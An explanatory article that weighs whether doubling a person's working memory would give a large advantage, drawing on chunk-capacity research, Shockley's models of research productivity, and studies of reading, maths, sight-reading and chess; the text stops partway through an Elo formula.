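# Would Doubling a Person's Working Memory Give Them a Large Advantage Over Others?

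## What working memory is and what doubling it would mean

Working memory is the limited mental store that holds information for a few seconds while a person reasons with it. *Working memory, intelligence, and life success* (Mashburn, Burgoyne and Engle, 2023) gives the example of working out (3 × 17) + 2 in your head, which requires remembering 51 while you add the 2. Most adults can keep about four separate things in working memory at once, whereas long-term memory keeps taking in new facts for a lifetime. People differ in how much they can hold, and those who hold more tend to reason better, which is one reason psychologists have spent decades measuring it.

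Because working memory holds so little, people may wonder whether humans have far too little of it and would gain greatly from more. One reason to think so is that a hundred-word sentence introducing an unfamiliar idea is hard to follow, while the same idea spread over a page is easy. Natural selection may never have favoured a larger store, because the existing one was good enough for the lives human ancestors led (chimpanzees, after all, beat people on some tests of short-term memory). A larger store is also easier to picture than greater general intelligence, since one can imagine a brain with twice as many of whatever structures hold the current contents of working memory.

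Nobody has built such a brain or doubled anyone's general working memory by other means, so all the evidence about the effects is indirect. How indirect it is depends on what "double" means, which isn't obvious.

### Storage and control

In the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974, working memory has a central executive that directs attention and two stores, a phonological loop for speech and a visuospatial sketchpad for images. Storage is how much the two stores can hold, and control is how well the executive manages what goes in, what stays and what to drop. Someone with plenty of storage and poor control could repeat long lists in a quiet room but lose them when a phone rings.

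Working memory tests differ in how much they depend on storage and control. In a simple span test, people hear a list and repeat it. A complex span test adds a second task. In a well-known version called operation span, people answer yes or no to a problem such as "Does (4 × 2) + 2 = 10?" and then see a letter. After several rounds of this, they have to recall all the letters. A few letters would be easy to remember on their own, but as Mashburn and colleagues describe it, each problem pulls attention off the letters, and the person has to solve it, let go of the answer and get back to the list in time for the next letter. The score is a number of letters, but it depends on both storage and control, so a person who doubled their score would not necessarily have doubled either one.

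### Seven, or four

Working memory capacity is counted in chunks, which are groups of items remembered as one. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve unrelated letters are too many for almost anyone to remember, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

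George Miller made chunks famous in a 1956 paper on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two". People can tell apart about six or seven categories of a stimulus and can recall about as many chunks. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller only cautiously raised the question of whether this match was more than a coincidence. Cowan thinks the seven was probably a rhetorical device, and that Miller cared more about chunking as a way to fit more into limited memory.

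Cowan's own estimate is about four chunks. People can repeat about seven digits because they rehearse under their breath and group digits into pairs or dates as they listen, so a span of seven digits overstates the number of separate chunks. To measure the store itself, an experimenter has to prevent both rehearsal and grouping. In one experiment that Cowan describes, adults played a computer game, matching pictures whose names rhymed, while ignoring a voice reading digits through headphones. Now and then the game vanished and they had to report the latest list. Because their attention was on the game, they had little chance to rehearse or group the digits. The 35 adults put an average of 3.51 digits in the right place, regardless of the length of the list. When they paid attention to the digits, they averaged 5.43. First graders averaged 2.34 on the ignored lists.

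Other methods give similar estimates. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments in which Chen and Cowan suppressed rehearsal. People recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

Expertise seems mainly to increase the size of chunks. Cowan notes that expert chess players hold larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. A few people have trained themselves to repeat up to 80 digits by recoding them into familiar strings such as running times. So people can already double what they recall in a subject they know well, with no change in the working memory store. But the store still matters for learning. On Cowan's account, a person who builds a new chunk on the spot has to hold all its parts in the focus of attention at once, which limits the chunk to about four parts. If that is right, someone with eight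 places could hold twice as many chunks and also build new ones twice as large.

The modelling paper *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two competing theories of what limits working memory. According to the slots theory, each item occupies one of about four slots, and any further items are lost. According to the resource theory, people can hold any number of items, but the items share a fixed pool of resources, so each added item makes the others less precise. Doubling that pool might let a person hold twice as many items with the same precision, or the same number more precisely.

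### Why an IQ cannot double

If the slots theory is roughly right, "double" has a plain meaning for working memory, because zero chunks means nothing held and eight is twice four. It has no such meaning for IQ, which is based on rank. IQ is the usual score for general cognitive ability, which is what different mental tests measure in common. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Test makers convert a person's rank among people of the same age into a number on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual unit of spread around an average. On the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, which for IQ means between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 130 is two SDs above average and ahead of about 98% of people, but this doesn't mean they have 30% more ability than someone who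 scores 100.

Doubling the average person's IQ would take it from 100 to 200, which is 6.7 SDs above average. But the average of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and an SD of 100, doubling the same person's score would take it from 500 to 1,000, which is 5 SDs above average. "Doubled intelligence" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how many SDs they mean, or which tasks the person could now do.

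Counts of items have troubles of their own. Many laboratories measure visual working memory by flashing up some coloured squares and asking, a second later, whether one of them has changed. They then compute

K = N × (H − F)

where N is the number of squares, H is the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls the same, and F is the share of changed squares that the person wrongly calls the same. With six squares, an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.2, K comes to 3.6 items. In 2022 Williams, Robinson and colleagues, in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, shifted how readily people gave one answer over the other. K rose by roughly 30%, with no change in the underlying memory. That is nearly a third of the way to a "doubling", from a change of instructions.

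Williams and colleagues conclude that memories vary continuously in strength, so a count of them is the wrong measure. Balaban, Fukuda and Luria (2019), in *What can half a million change detection trials tell us*, tested more than 3,800 people and interpreted their data as favouring slots. Yet they too found that K depended on more than storage space, since the estimates were lower for larger displays and correlated closely with a measure of attentional control. They concluded that people differ both in how much storage they have and in how efficiently they use it.

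### How rare eight chunks would be

For all that, a count allows a rough calculation that IQ does not. Cowan's 35 adults averaged 3.51 digits on the ignored lists, with an SD of 0.94. Eight chunks, twice the round figure of four, would lie

(8 − 3.51) / 0.94 ≈ 4.8 SDs

above the average. On a normal curve about 1 person in 1.1 million scores that high, or some 7,000 people in a world of eight billion. An IQ of the same rarity would be about 172.

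The answer depends heavily on the average, the SD and the task used. Doubling the measured average of 3.51 exactly, to 7.02, puts a person 3.7 SDs above average, a level about 1 person in 10,600 would reach. Rounding 3.51 up to four before doubling makes such a person a hundred times rarer. The SD is also uncertain. With a sample of 35, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.23, so the share of people who can hold eight chunks could be anywhere from 1 in 600 million to 1 in 8,000. Switching tasks changes the answer even more. When the same adults attended to the lists, they averaged 5.43 with an SD of 0.78. Doubling that average would put a person 7 SDs above it, and under a normal curve only about 1 person in 600 billion would score that high.

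These calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape far from the middle, where there are no observations to check it. The adults' scores on ignored lists ranged from about 2 to almost 6, but no list was longer than the listener's ordinary digit span, so the test would have missed most people who could hold eight items. Scores on the coloured-squares test in *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance* ranged from 1.78 to 4.89. Cowan gives two to six chunks as the full range for individuals, and he mentions a graduate student who reached about six after months on the tests. Double the average capacity would fall outside that range, and studies of how ordinary people differ provide no direct evidence about capacities that large.

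### The tie to fluid intelligence

Much of the interest in working memory comes from its link with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning rather than from learned knowledge. The link is measured as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. In 1990, Kyllonen and Christal reported correlations between 0.80 and 0.90 from more than 2,000 people, and for a while it looked as if the two abilities might be nearly the same. Mashburn and colleagues now put the figure closer to 0.70, citing 2005 analyses by groups led by Ackerman, Kane and Oberauer. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so the two abilities share about half of their variation.

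Those groups disagreed with each other. Ackerman's stressed how much the two abilities differ, and Kane's replied that the link was stronger than Ackerman's figures implied. Much of the disagreement is about method. A single span test and a single reasoning test may correlate at only 0.2 or 0.3, because each is a noisy and partial measure. Researchers who give several tests of each kind can extract what each set has in common and correlate that instead, which gives a higher figure. For example, if a span test correlates at 0.65 with the ability behind it, a reasoning test correlates at 0.70 with the ability behind it, and the two abilities correlate at 0.70, then the two tests will correlate at 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 0.32.

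Estimates for a doubled working memory depend heavily on which correlation is used. If the correlation is 0.70, a person 4.8 SDs above average in working memory has an expected fluid intelligence 0.70 × 4.8, or about 3.4, SDs above average, which is an IQ of about 150. If it is 0.3, the expected IQ is about 122. Both figures assume that the relation stays linear well beyond the data. They also describe someone who already has such a working memory, and a correlation cannot show whether enlarging a person's working memory would improve their reasoning.

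Researchers also disagree about which part of working memory explains its link with fluid intelligence. Engle and colleagues found in 1999 that working memory capacity predicted fluid intelligence even after they controlled for short-term storage, but storage added no predictive power once they controlled for working memory capacity. In later work from the same laboratory, attention control was almost indistinguishable from general ability, with a loading of 0.98 on the common factor. The review *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* also treats complex span tasks mainly as measures of attention control. If that is right, extra storage without extra attention control might do little to improve reasoning.

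Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, give a reason to doubt that working memory capacity reflects control of attention. They tested 270 people on four kinds of working-memory task and two tasks that require resisting a misleading cue. Working memory capacity correlated very strongly with fluid intelligence and hardly at all with resisting the cue. They think capacity reflects the ability to build, maintain and update arbitrary links between things, such as which word went with which place. The result weakens the attention view but doesn't refute it, because tasks with misleading cues often rely on small differences in reaction time and so may be poor measures of control.

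### What could double, and for whom

"Doubling working memory" can therefore mean quite different changes. The literal one is storing eight chunks instead of four, with everything else unchanged. Brown University (2025) reports a simulation in which a computer model with plenty of storage but no ability to chunk used the space poorly, and was worse at storing and retrieving items than a model that had learned to group similar colours. A person with added storage could still chunk, so the simulation shows only that having more storage doesn't guarantee using it well.

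Someone might instead gain better control of attention. They would still hold about four chunks, but would keep them through interruptions and drop them promptly once they were out of date. Complex span scores would rise, and if Engle's laboratory is right, reasoning would improve more than it would from added storage alone. But control has no natural unit, so nobody can say what doubling it would mean.

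The loosest reading of "doubling working memory" is raising general cognitive ability, which would bring better reasoning, faster learning and a larger working memory together. Employers, armies and schools have tested general ability far more often than working memory, so most of the evidence on careers and incomes is about general ability. "Doubling" is also less meaningful on this reading than on any other.

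The effect of doubling working memory also depends on whether one person gains or everyone does. If one applicant to a medical school with a hundred places doubles her working memory, she may well take a place from somebody else, but if every applicant does, the number of places stays the same. When she alone improves, her gain is a positional advantage, a benefit that comes from being ahead of others and vanishes if everyone improves equally. If she later discovers a better treatment, its value to patients does not depend on how clever other doctors are. A high salary usually reflects some of both kinds of benefit, and comparing people's pay cannot separate them.

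## Models of how output grows with the number of ideas held in mind

If someone could hold eight chunks, how much more they would discover or invent would depend on how fast output rises with capacity. The best-known attempt to work that out is William Shockley's 1957 paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. Shockley was a physicist who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for advocating eugenics. In one of the paper's two models, doubling the number of ideas a scientist can hold in mind multiplies the chances of an invention by 70, while in the other, doubling any single ability only doubles output.

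### Shockley's data

Shockley managed a research group at Bell Laboratories and wanted to know how much researchers differ in output, so he collected publication and patent records from Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories. Most researchers had published very little, a few had published a great deal, and some produced papers at least fifty times as fast as others. Gaps that wide are unusual in other competitive fields. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, contrasts this with the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics, where third place was a tenth of a second behind Usain Bolt.

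Researchers' output in Shockley's laboratories roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output was normally distributed. Each SD above the median therefore multiplies output by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. If one SD triples output, a researcher two SDs above the median publishes nine times as much as the median researcher, and a researcher three SDs above publishes 27 times as much. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution.

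Shockley's Brookhaven sample had only 88 people, but much larger samples look similar. In *Publish or perish*, Fronczak and colleagues found that a log-normal curve described the output of more than three million authors well, as did a curve made of two power laws. Their data came from INSPEC, a database of scientific and technical papers. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) uses authors' shares of papers in six journals and finds a log-normal curve with a heavier tail, so the most prolific authors were even further ahead than a log-normal curve implies. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) found log-normal publication counts among 26,876 holders of a prestigious Brazilian research fellowship.

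The pattern is real, but it isn't enough to identify its cause. A scientist whose first papers do well gets grants, students and invitations, which lead to more papers. This cumulative advantage can also produce a log-normal curve, even if everybody starts out equally able. Zener (1970) mentions another theory, which he had developed to explain Shockley's data.

The number of papers a scientist publishes is also a crude measure of discovery. In some fields a laboratory technician may be an author on more than a hundred papers, and according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, most of the scientists who publish prolifically make no long-lasting contribution. Great scientists do tend to publish a lot, however.

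### Counting combinations

Shockley's first model assumes that an inventor has to have several ideas in mind at the same moment to see how they fit together. Call the number of ideas the invention requires k, and the number the person can hold m. If the contents of the person's mind at any moment are a random draw from everything they know, the chance that all k of the right ideas are there together is proportional to the number of different sets of k ideas that can be picked out of m. Mathematicians call this number "m choose k":

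C(m, k) = m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1) / (k × (k − 1) × … × 1)

If an invention requires four ideas, a person who can hold only four in mind has one set of four at a time. A person who can hold five has five sets, since there are five ways to leave one idea out. Capacities of six, seven and eight give 15, 35 and 70 sets. (Shockley's paper prints 30 for a capacity of seven, but the formula gives 35.) Doubling capacity from four to eight therefore makes the invention 70 times as likely at any given moment.

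That figure depends heavily on how many ideas the invention requires:

| Ideas required | Sets with capacity 4 | Capacity 5 | Capacity 6 | Capacity 7 | Capacity 8 | Gain from doubling 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 4.7-fold |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 56 | 14-fold |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 | 70-fold |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 56 | from impossible to possible |

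The gain from doubling also depends on how many ideas a person can hold to begin with. Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of young adults at three to five meaningful items. If an invention requires four ideas, going from five to ten multiplies the number of possible sets by 42. Someone who starts at three could not have made the invention at all, but can form 15 sets after doubling to six. The 70-fold gain is so large because the person starts with a capacity of four, exactly enough for one set.

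### Eight hurdles

In the second model, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, make use of criticism, summon the determination to submit the paper, and persist through the revisions. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, then

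output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight has 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times the average output. This explains how a researcher can be far more prolific than their colleagues without being extraordinary at anything. But someone who is twice as good as average at one of the eight and average at the other seven produces only twice the average output.

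The two models disagree because working memory affects a different number of terms in each. In "m choose k", a larger capacity increases every term of a product. Raising capacity from four to eight replaces 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 with 8 × 7 × 6 × 5, so the four terms grow by factors of 2, 2.33, 3 and 5, which multiply to 70. In the hurdle model, a larger capacity increases only one term, unless it helps with several hurdles. It might well help someone find problems, work on them, recognise results and write, though it is hard to see why it would make anyone more determined to submit a paper. If doubling capacity made a researcher 50% better at four hurdles, output would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴), but nobody knows whether 50% is the right figure.

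The models imply very different ranks. On the illustrative curve above, where each SD triples output, doubling a median researcher's output would put them ahead of about 74% of their colleagues, and multiplying it by 70 would put them in about the top 1 in 18,000.

Taken literally, the hurdle model also has a ceiling. Nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time, so a researcher who already clears one 70% of the time can raise their output by at most 43% by getting better at it. Failing at another hurdle can also cancel the gain, as when a person with an enormous working memory never finishes a manuscript and so publishes nothing. McGill points out in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* that being really bad at just one of the eight hurdles is enough to make the whole product very small.

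Neither model includes time. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with many steps, notes that once some stages have improved, the rest become a severe bottleneck. Suppose a paper takes a year, with six months spent finding the idea and six months on experiments and writing. If the researcher becomes 70 times faster at finding ideas, that stage takes less than three days, but the rest still takes six months, so output rises from one paper a year to just under two. A theorist who works alone and writes quickly might gain much more, and a biologist waiting for mice to age would gain less.

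Shockley noticed that pay varies much less than output. The best-paid researchers earned perhaps 50% to 100% more than their peers, while their output could be ten times the average or more. So even if a doubled working memory made someone much more productive, their salary might not rise in proportion.

### How many variables people can consider together

The first model matters only if some problems force people to consider several things at once. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, designed a task to do that. They showed participants bar graphs of invented findings on everyday topics and asked them to choose the wording that correctly described each graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data.

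A simple graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable (fresh or frozen) depends on a second (flavour). In a three-way interaction, the size of that dependence changes with a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Each variable in the experiment had two values, so a five-way interaction covers 32 combinations. To separate the effect of complexity from that of the amount of material, the researchers made comparisons such as two two-way interactions against one three-way interaction with the same number of bars and about as much text.

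Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can handle at most about four variables at once. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that participants' confidence fell along with their performance. It also warned that workers who face too many interacting variables may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure.

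This is the best evidence here for something like Shockley's first model. If a problem depends on five variables that can't be separated, someone who can process eight can solve it while everyone else guesses, and no ratio captures that advantage. But the experiment varied the problems, not the people, and no participant had a capacity of eight. It also provides little evidence about how common such problems are. Halford and colleagues had to take care to stop participants from breaking the task into parts, but a scientist would do just that. A statistician faced with a real five-way interaction would fit a model on a computer and look at the pieces one at a time.

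The gain also depends on how well a person can remember the links between ideas, which they need to see how the ideas fit together. Four ideas have six pairwise links, and eight have 28. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember word lists of varying length and then tested them on one of the words. They made more errors with longer lists, but nearly all the errors were other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. If the same is true of ideas, a person with room for eight ideas but no better memory for the links would gain much less than 70-fold.

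### Notes, chunks and colleagues

In Shockley's first model, the inventor searches at random, without taking notes, grouping ideas into chunks or getting help from others. Each of these assumptions makes a large working memory look more valuable than it is.

Random search is the least realistic assumption. A chemist trying to design a better battery doesn't draw ideas at random from everything she knows. Her knowledge of batteries brings relevant ideas to mind together, and the better it does this, the less she needs to hold many ideas in mind in the hope that the right ones are among them.

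Notes let someone with a capacity of four find, more slowly, a combination that an eight-chunk mind could have seen at once. That person can write eight ideas on a page and go through all 70 sets of four. At ten seconds a set, this tedious search takes about 12 minutes, though ten seconds may be far too short to judge whether four ideas make an invention. In Shockley's defense, an inventor may not know which eight ideas to write down.

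Chunking lowers k, the number of items an invention requires someone to hold in mind at once. If two of the four ideas are familiar enough together to form a single chunk, k falls to three, and doubling capacity gives a 14-fold gain instead of a 70-fold one. If the four ideas form two chunks, the gain is 4.7-fold. Experts' memory relies largely on such chunks, so the model implies that a larger working memory would help most in new fields, where nobody has yet learned which ideas belong together.

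Colleagues can supply an idea or skill that a researcher lacks. Several scientists who commented on McGill's essay pointed out that a researcher who is bad at writing can find a co-author who is good at it. Collaboration reduces the penalty for a weak factor, but it may also increase the reward for a very strong one, since a person with exceptional ideas can leave the rest of the work to others.

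The evidence on whether collaboration raises output is mixed. In the Brazilian data, the number of co-authors varied in a regular way with the number of papers, while the reverse relation was much messier. Frota and colleagues take this to suggest that publishing a lot attracts collaborators more than having collaborators increases output. But they used career totals, which don't show which came first, and the asymmetry was clear mainly in fields organised around laboratories. They also cite a study by Ductor that followed economists over time and found that co-authorship raised output.

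### Reasons a small store might help

John Sweller, the educational psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, used nearly the same arithmetic as Shockley to argue that working memory ought to be small. He reasoned that when people meet something entirely new, they have no knowledge of how its parts fit together. They have to test arrangements to find ones that work, a process he compared to natural selection acting on random mutations. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways and eight items in 40,320, so a learner who had to test every order would be much worse off with eight. Researchers still make the comparison with evolution. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous* (2024) draws lessons for teaching from it.

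Shockley treats each extra combination as an effortless chance of success, while Sweller treats it as another thing to check. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how people recognise a good combination. If they notice the right four ideas as soon as they have them in mind, as in a sudden insight, extra sets add little work. If each set needs separate attention, a person with eight places has 70 times as many sets of four to check and no more time. Sweller's argument seems too strong, though, because a person with eight places could consider only four items whenever that worked better. The argument needs some reason why people with a large store couldn't do that.

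In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex*, Soni and Frank (2025) use Brown University's simulation of chunking to explain why the model with plenty of storage but no chunking used its space poorly. The networks learn by trial and error where to store each item, and having many slots makes it harder to identify which storage decisions led to a reward. Chunking networks reuse the same few slots, so they have fewer possible solutions to explore. Soni and Frank suggest that this may be why working memory is limited. If so, a person whose working memory suddenly doubled might need a long time to learn to manage it, though the simulation doesn't show that they would never learn.

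The psychologist Yaakov Kareev made a different, statistical case for a small working memory. People often judge whether two things go together from the few examples they can keep in mind. *Through a Narrow Window* (Kareev, Lieberman and Lev, 1997) starts from the fact that correlations in small samples are skewed, so when a true correlation exists, a small sample will often show a stronger one. In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000), Kareev calculated that for correlations above 0.5 between two yes-or-no variables, samples of about seven are the most likely to exaggerate. A limited memory would then help people notice strong correlations early by making them look stronger.

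In a simplified example, a person with a smaller memory can notice a real pattern more often, but also sees more patterns that aren't there. Suppose the colour of an envelope correctly indicates the mark on the coin inside it 80% of the time. Someone who remembers four envelopes will see a perfect match 41% of the time, and someone who remembers eight will see one 17% of the time. If both wait for a perfect match before they believe in a pattern, the person with the smaller memory notices it more often. But when colour and mark are unrelated, four envelopes still match perfectly 6% of the time, against 0.4% for eight. The person with the larger memory does better if both accept a match of three quarters or more. They then detect the real pattern about equally often (82% for four envelopes and 80% for eight), but the person with four sees a pattern that isn't there 31% of the time, against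 14% for the person with eight.

Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, found much the same in a simulation. They drew samples of five and of ten, some from a population with a correlation of 0.56 and some from one with no correlation, and scored each sample size by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. Samples of five scored higher when the threshold for reporting a correlation was a sample correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, while samples of ten scored higher when it was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

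Juslin and Olsson also objected, in 2005, that Kareev had looked only at cases where a correlation existed and ignored how likely one was given what the observer saw. Kareev replied the same year, in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold*, that carefully weighing the benefits and harms of every outcome supported his original analysis, and that his critics had blurred the difference between weak and strong correlations. He may be right that small samples help when missing a strong correlation is much worse than a false alarm. But a person with a larger memory could require less evidence before inferring a correlation, or ignore half the examples, so the statistics alone give no reason to prefer less memory.

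Experiments are a better test, because real people may not use their memory well. In the 1997 study, people with shorter digit spans were better at predicting the mark on a coin from the colour of its envelope. Gaissmaier, in *Learning and Strategy Selection in Probabilistic Environments*, repeated the experiment twice, found the advantage once, and called it weak and unstable. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, proposed that people with short spans make simpler predictions rather than seeing exaggerated correlations. Always guessing the more common mark is the best strategy in this task, while people with more capacity may look for patterns that aren't there. When the experimenters changed the relation between colour and mark partway through, people with longer spans did better, which fits simple predictions but not exaggerated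 correlations. All of these results held only for men.

DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion about a task in which people learn to sort objects into categories. People with smaller working memories learned faster at first because they stuck to simple rules that were right more often than chance. So on some tasks, more capacity leads people to overthink, at least for a while. But these studies compared ordinary people whose spans differed only somewhat, and the effects were fragile, so they are weak evidence that doubling working memory would be a handicap.

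### Facts that would tell the models apart

The log-normal curve is not evidence for one of Shockley's models over the other, because both produce roughly that curve. The hurdle model does so by multiplying eight factors. In the combination model, output would be heavily skewed even if capacity followed a normal curve, because each extra chunk multiplies output.

Data on how steeply output rises with capacity within the normal range would be much more informative. Among Cowan's adults, one SD on the ignored lists was about 27% of the average score. For inventions that require four ideas, the combination model implies that a person one SD above average produces roughly five to eight times as much as an average person, depending on how one treats fractions of a chunk. If performance on one hurdle instead rises in direct proportion to capacity, the same person produces 27% more. The gap between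 these predictions should be visible even with imperfect tests, provided that the researchers being compared work in the same field and have similar resources. Records of patent rates by test score come closest to this comparison, but the tests measured general cognitive ability, not working memory.

An experiment could also compare people who can hold three chunks with people who can hold five, using problems that require different numbers of ideas. Under the combination model, the second group should be 3.3 times as likely to find a solution that combines two unfamiliar ideas, and ten times as likely to find one that combines three. Letting people take notes, or teaching them the ideas beforehand as a single chunk, should shrink the gap. If the gap stays the same whatever the number of ideas, the combination model is wrong. If people with more capacity take longer because they try more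 combinations, that would support Sweller.

Data on scientists' careers can test both of Shockley's models. If fixed abilities explain the differences in how much scientists publish, the relative gaps between people of the same career age should stay about the same over time. If early success makes later success more likely, which is called cumulative advantage, the gaps should widen. Frota and colleagues found that inequality in publications rose steadily with career age, although inequality in the number of co-authors did not. Their sample contains only successful researchers with careers of at least ten years, and the gap in publications might also widen because abilities take time to show. But if cumulative advantage is real, a modest advantage from a better memory could grow into a large one over thirty years, and a person with an ordinary memory and a lucky start could end up just as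 far ahead.

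## How people with larger working memories perform in tests, skills and jobs

People who score higher on working memory tests tend to be better at reading and maths, but the link is moderate. In the main estimates, collected by Mashburn and colleagues, Daneman and Merikle combined 77 studies and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.52 between complex span scores and reading comprehension. Peng and colleagues combined 197 studies of reading skills of all kinds and found a lower average of 0.29. For maths, the average across 110 studies was 0.35, with word problems slightly higher (0.37) and geometry lower (0.23). Intelligence test scores correlate more strongly with school success, usually at 0.50 to 0.70.

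By the earlier calculation, a pupil with room for eight chunks would be 4.8 SDs above average in working memory. If the correlation with maths stayed linear that far beyond the data, the pupil would be about 1.7 SDs above average in maths. That would make them very good but not a prodigy, better than 95% of pupils or roughly the best in a class of twenty. Span tests are noisy, so the true slope is probably somewhat steeper.

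A large working memory might be a sign of a good start in life rather than a cause of good marks. Ahmed and colleagues followed 1,273 children from age four and a half to fifteen. At the start they asked the children to repeat words and sentences after a delay, and the scores predicted reading, maths and vocabulary more than ten years later. Once the researchers adjusted for how well the children were already doing at four and a half, most of their cognitive measures no longer predicted later results. Working memory still predicted how well the teenagers understood a paragraph, even after the researchers adjusted for family income, the mother's education and the home environment. But children who are good at language find it easier to repeat a sentence, so the test may partly measure language.

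A larger working memory may help pupils follow directions in class. Engle and colleagues gave 120 schoolchildren 45 sets of directions, such as pointing to the picture at the top of page three and copying it twice. Children with larger working memories followed the directions better, and their lead grew as the directions got more complicated. Shockley's combination model implies that a lead in inventing would similarly grow with the number of ideas an invention requires.

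Attention explains some of the benefit, though. McVay and Kane had more than 200 people read texts ranging from a short article on volcanoes to five chapters of *War and Peace*, and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. Readers with better attention control understood more and their minds wandered less, which accounted for part of the difference in understanding. A reader who could hold eight items in memory but daydreamed as much as most people would not get that part of the benefit.

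Attention control also gives the best evidence that something close to working memory matters beyond general ability. Martin and colleagues gave 171 young adults several multitasking tests. Attention control explained nearly a quarter of the variation in their scores, on top of what fluid intelligence and a practice version of the US military's entrance test explained. That is a lot, but the tests were computerised and only a stand-in for complex work.

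### Pianists and chess players

Experts may have less use for a large working memory than beginners do. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that skilled people gradually learn ways around basic mental limits, so general abilities stop mattering at the highest levels of skill. This circumvention-of-limits hypothesis fits the finding that chess experts hold larger chunks in memory than other players, but not more of them. If the hypothesis is right, doubling someone's working memory would speed up their training but help them little once they became an expert.

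Sight-reading is a good test because musicians play from a score they have never seen, so they can't have rehearsed the piece. Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested 57 pianists for their 2010 paper, *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences*. The pianists had done from 260 to more than 31,000 hours of deliberate practice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice accounted for nearly half of the variation in sight-reading, and working memory capacity for about another 7%. The abstract, which MindBlog (2010) reprinted, reports no evidence that practice reduced the effect of capacity.

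Seven per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, the square root of 0.07. Among equally practised pianists, someone 4.8 SDs above average in capacity would then sight-read about 1.3 SDs better than average. The slope for practice is much steeper, about 0.67, so roughly two SDs of extra practice would give the same advantage.

A study of 57 pianists is too small to show convincingly that practice makes no difference to the effect. Memory Key also mentions an earlier study of 52 accomplished pianists, which found no link between working memory and sight-reading. That may be because accomplished pianists are too alike. Correlations usually shrink when researchers study only a narrow range of cases (range restriction). Working memory tests also overlap heavily with intelligence tests, so the 7% may reflect general ability as much as working memory.

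Evidence from chess gives Ericsson more support. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Short-term and working memory, treated as one ability, correlated with chess skill at 0.25, about the same as fluid intelligence and mental speed (both 0.24). Fluid intelligence correlated less strongly with skill among players with official rankings (0.14) than among unranked ones (0.32), and less strongly among adults (0.11) than among the young (0.32). There were too few studies of memory to make the same comparisons.

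These comparisons are hard to interpret. All the adults were ranked and most of the young players weren't, so the effects of age and skill can't be separated. The researchers also measured ranked players' skill by tournament ratings and that of nearly all the unranked players by a chess test. Range restriction also lowers the correlation for ranked players, whose ratings had an average SD of 148 points, against 200 for the rating system as a whole. But the usual correction raises that correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19, so range restriction explains little of the gap.

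Chess ratings have the advantage that they convert into results. On the Elo system, a player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

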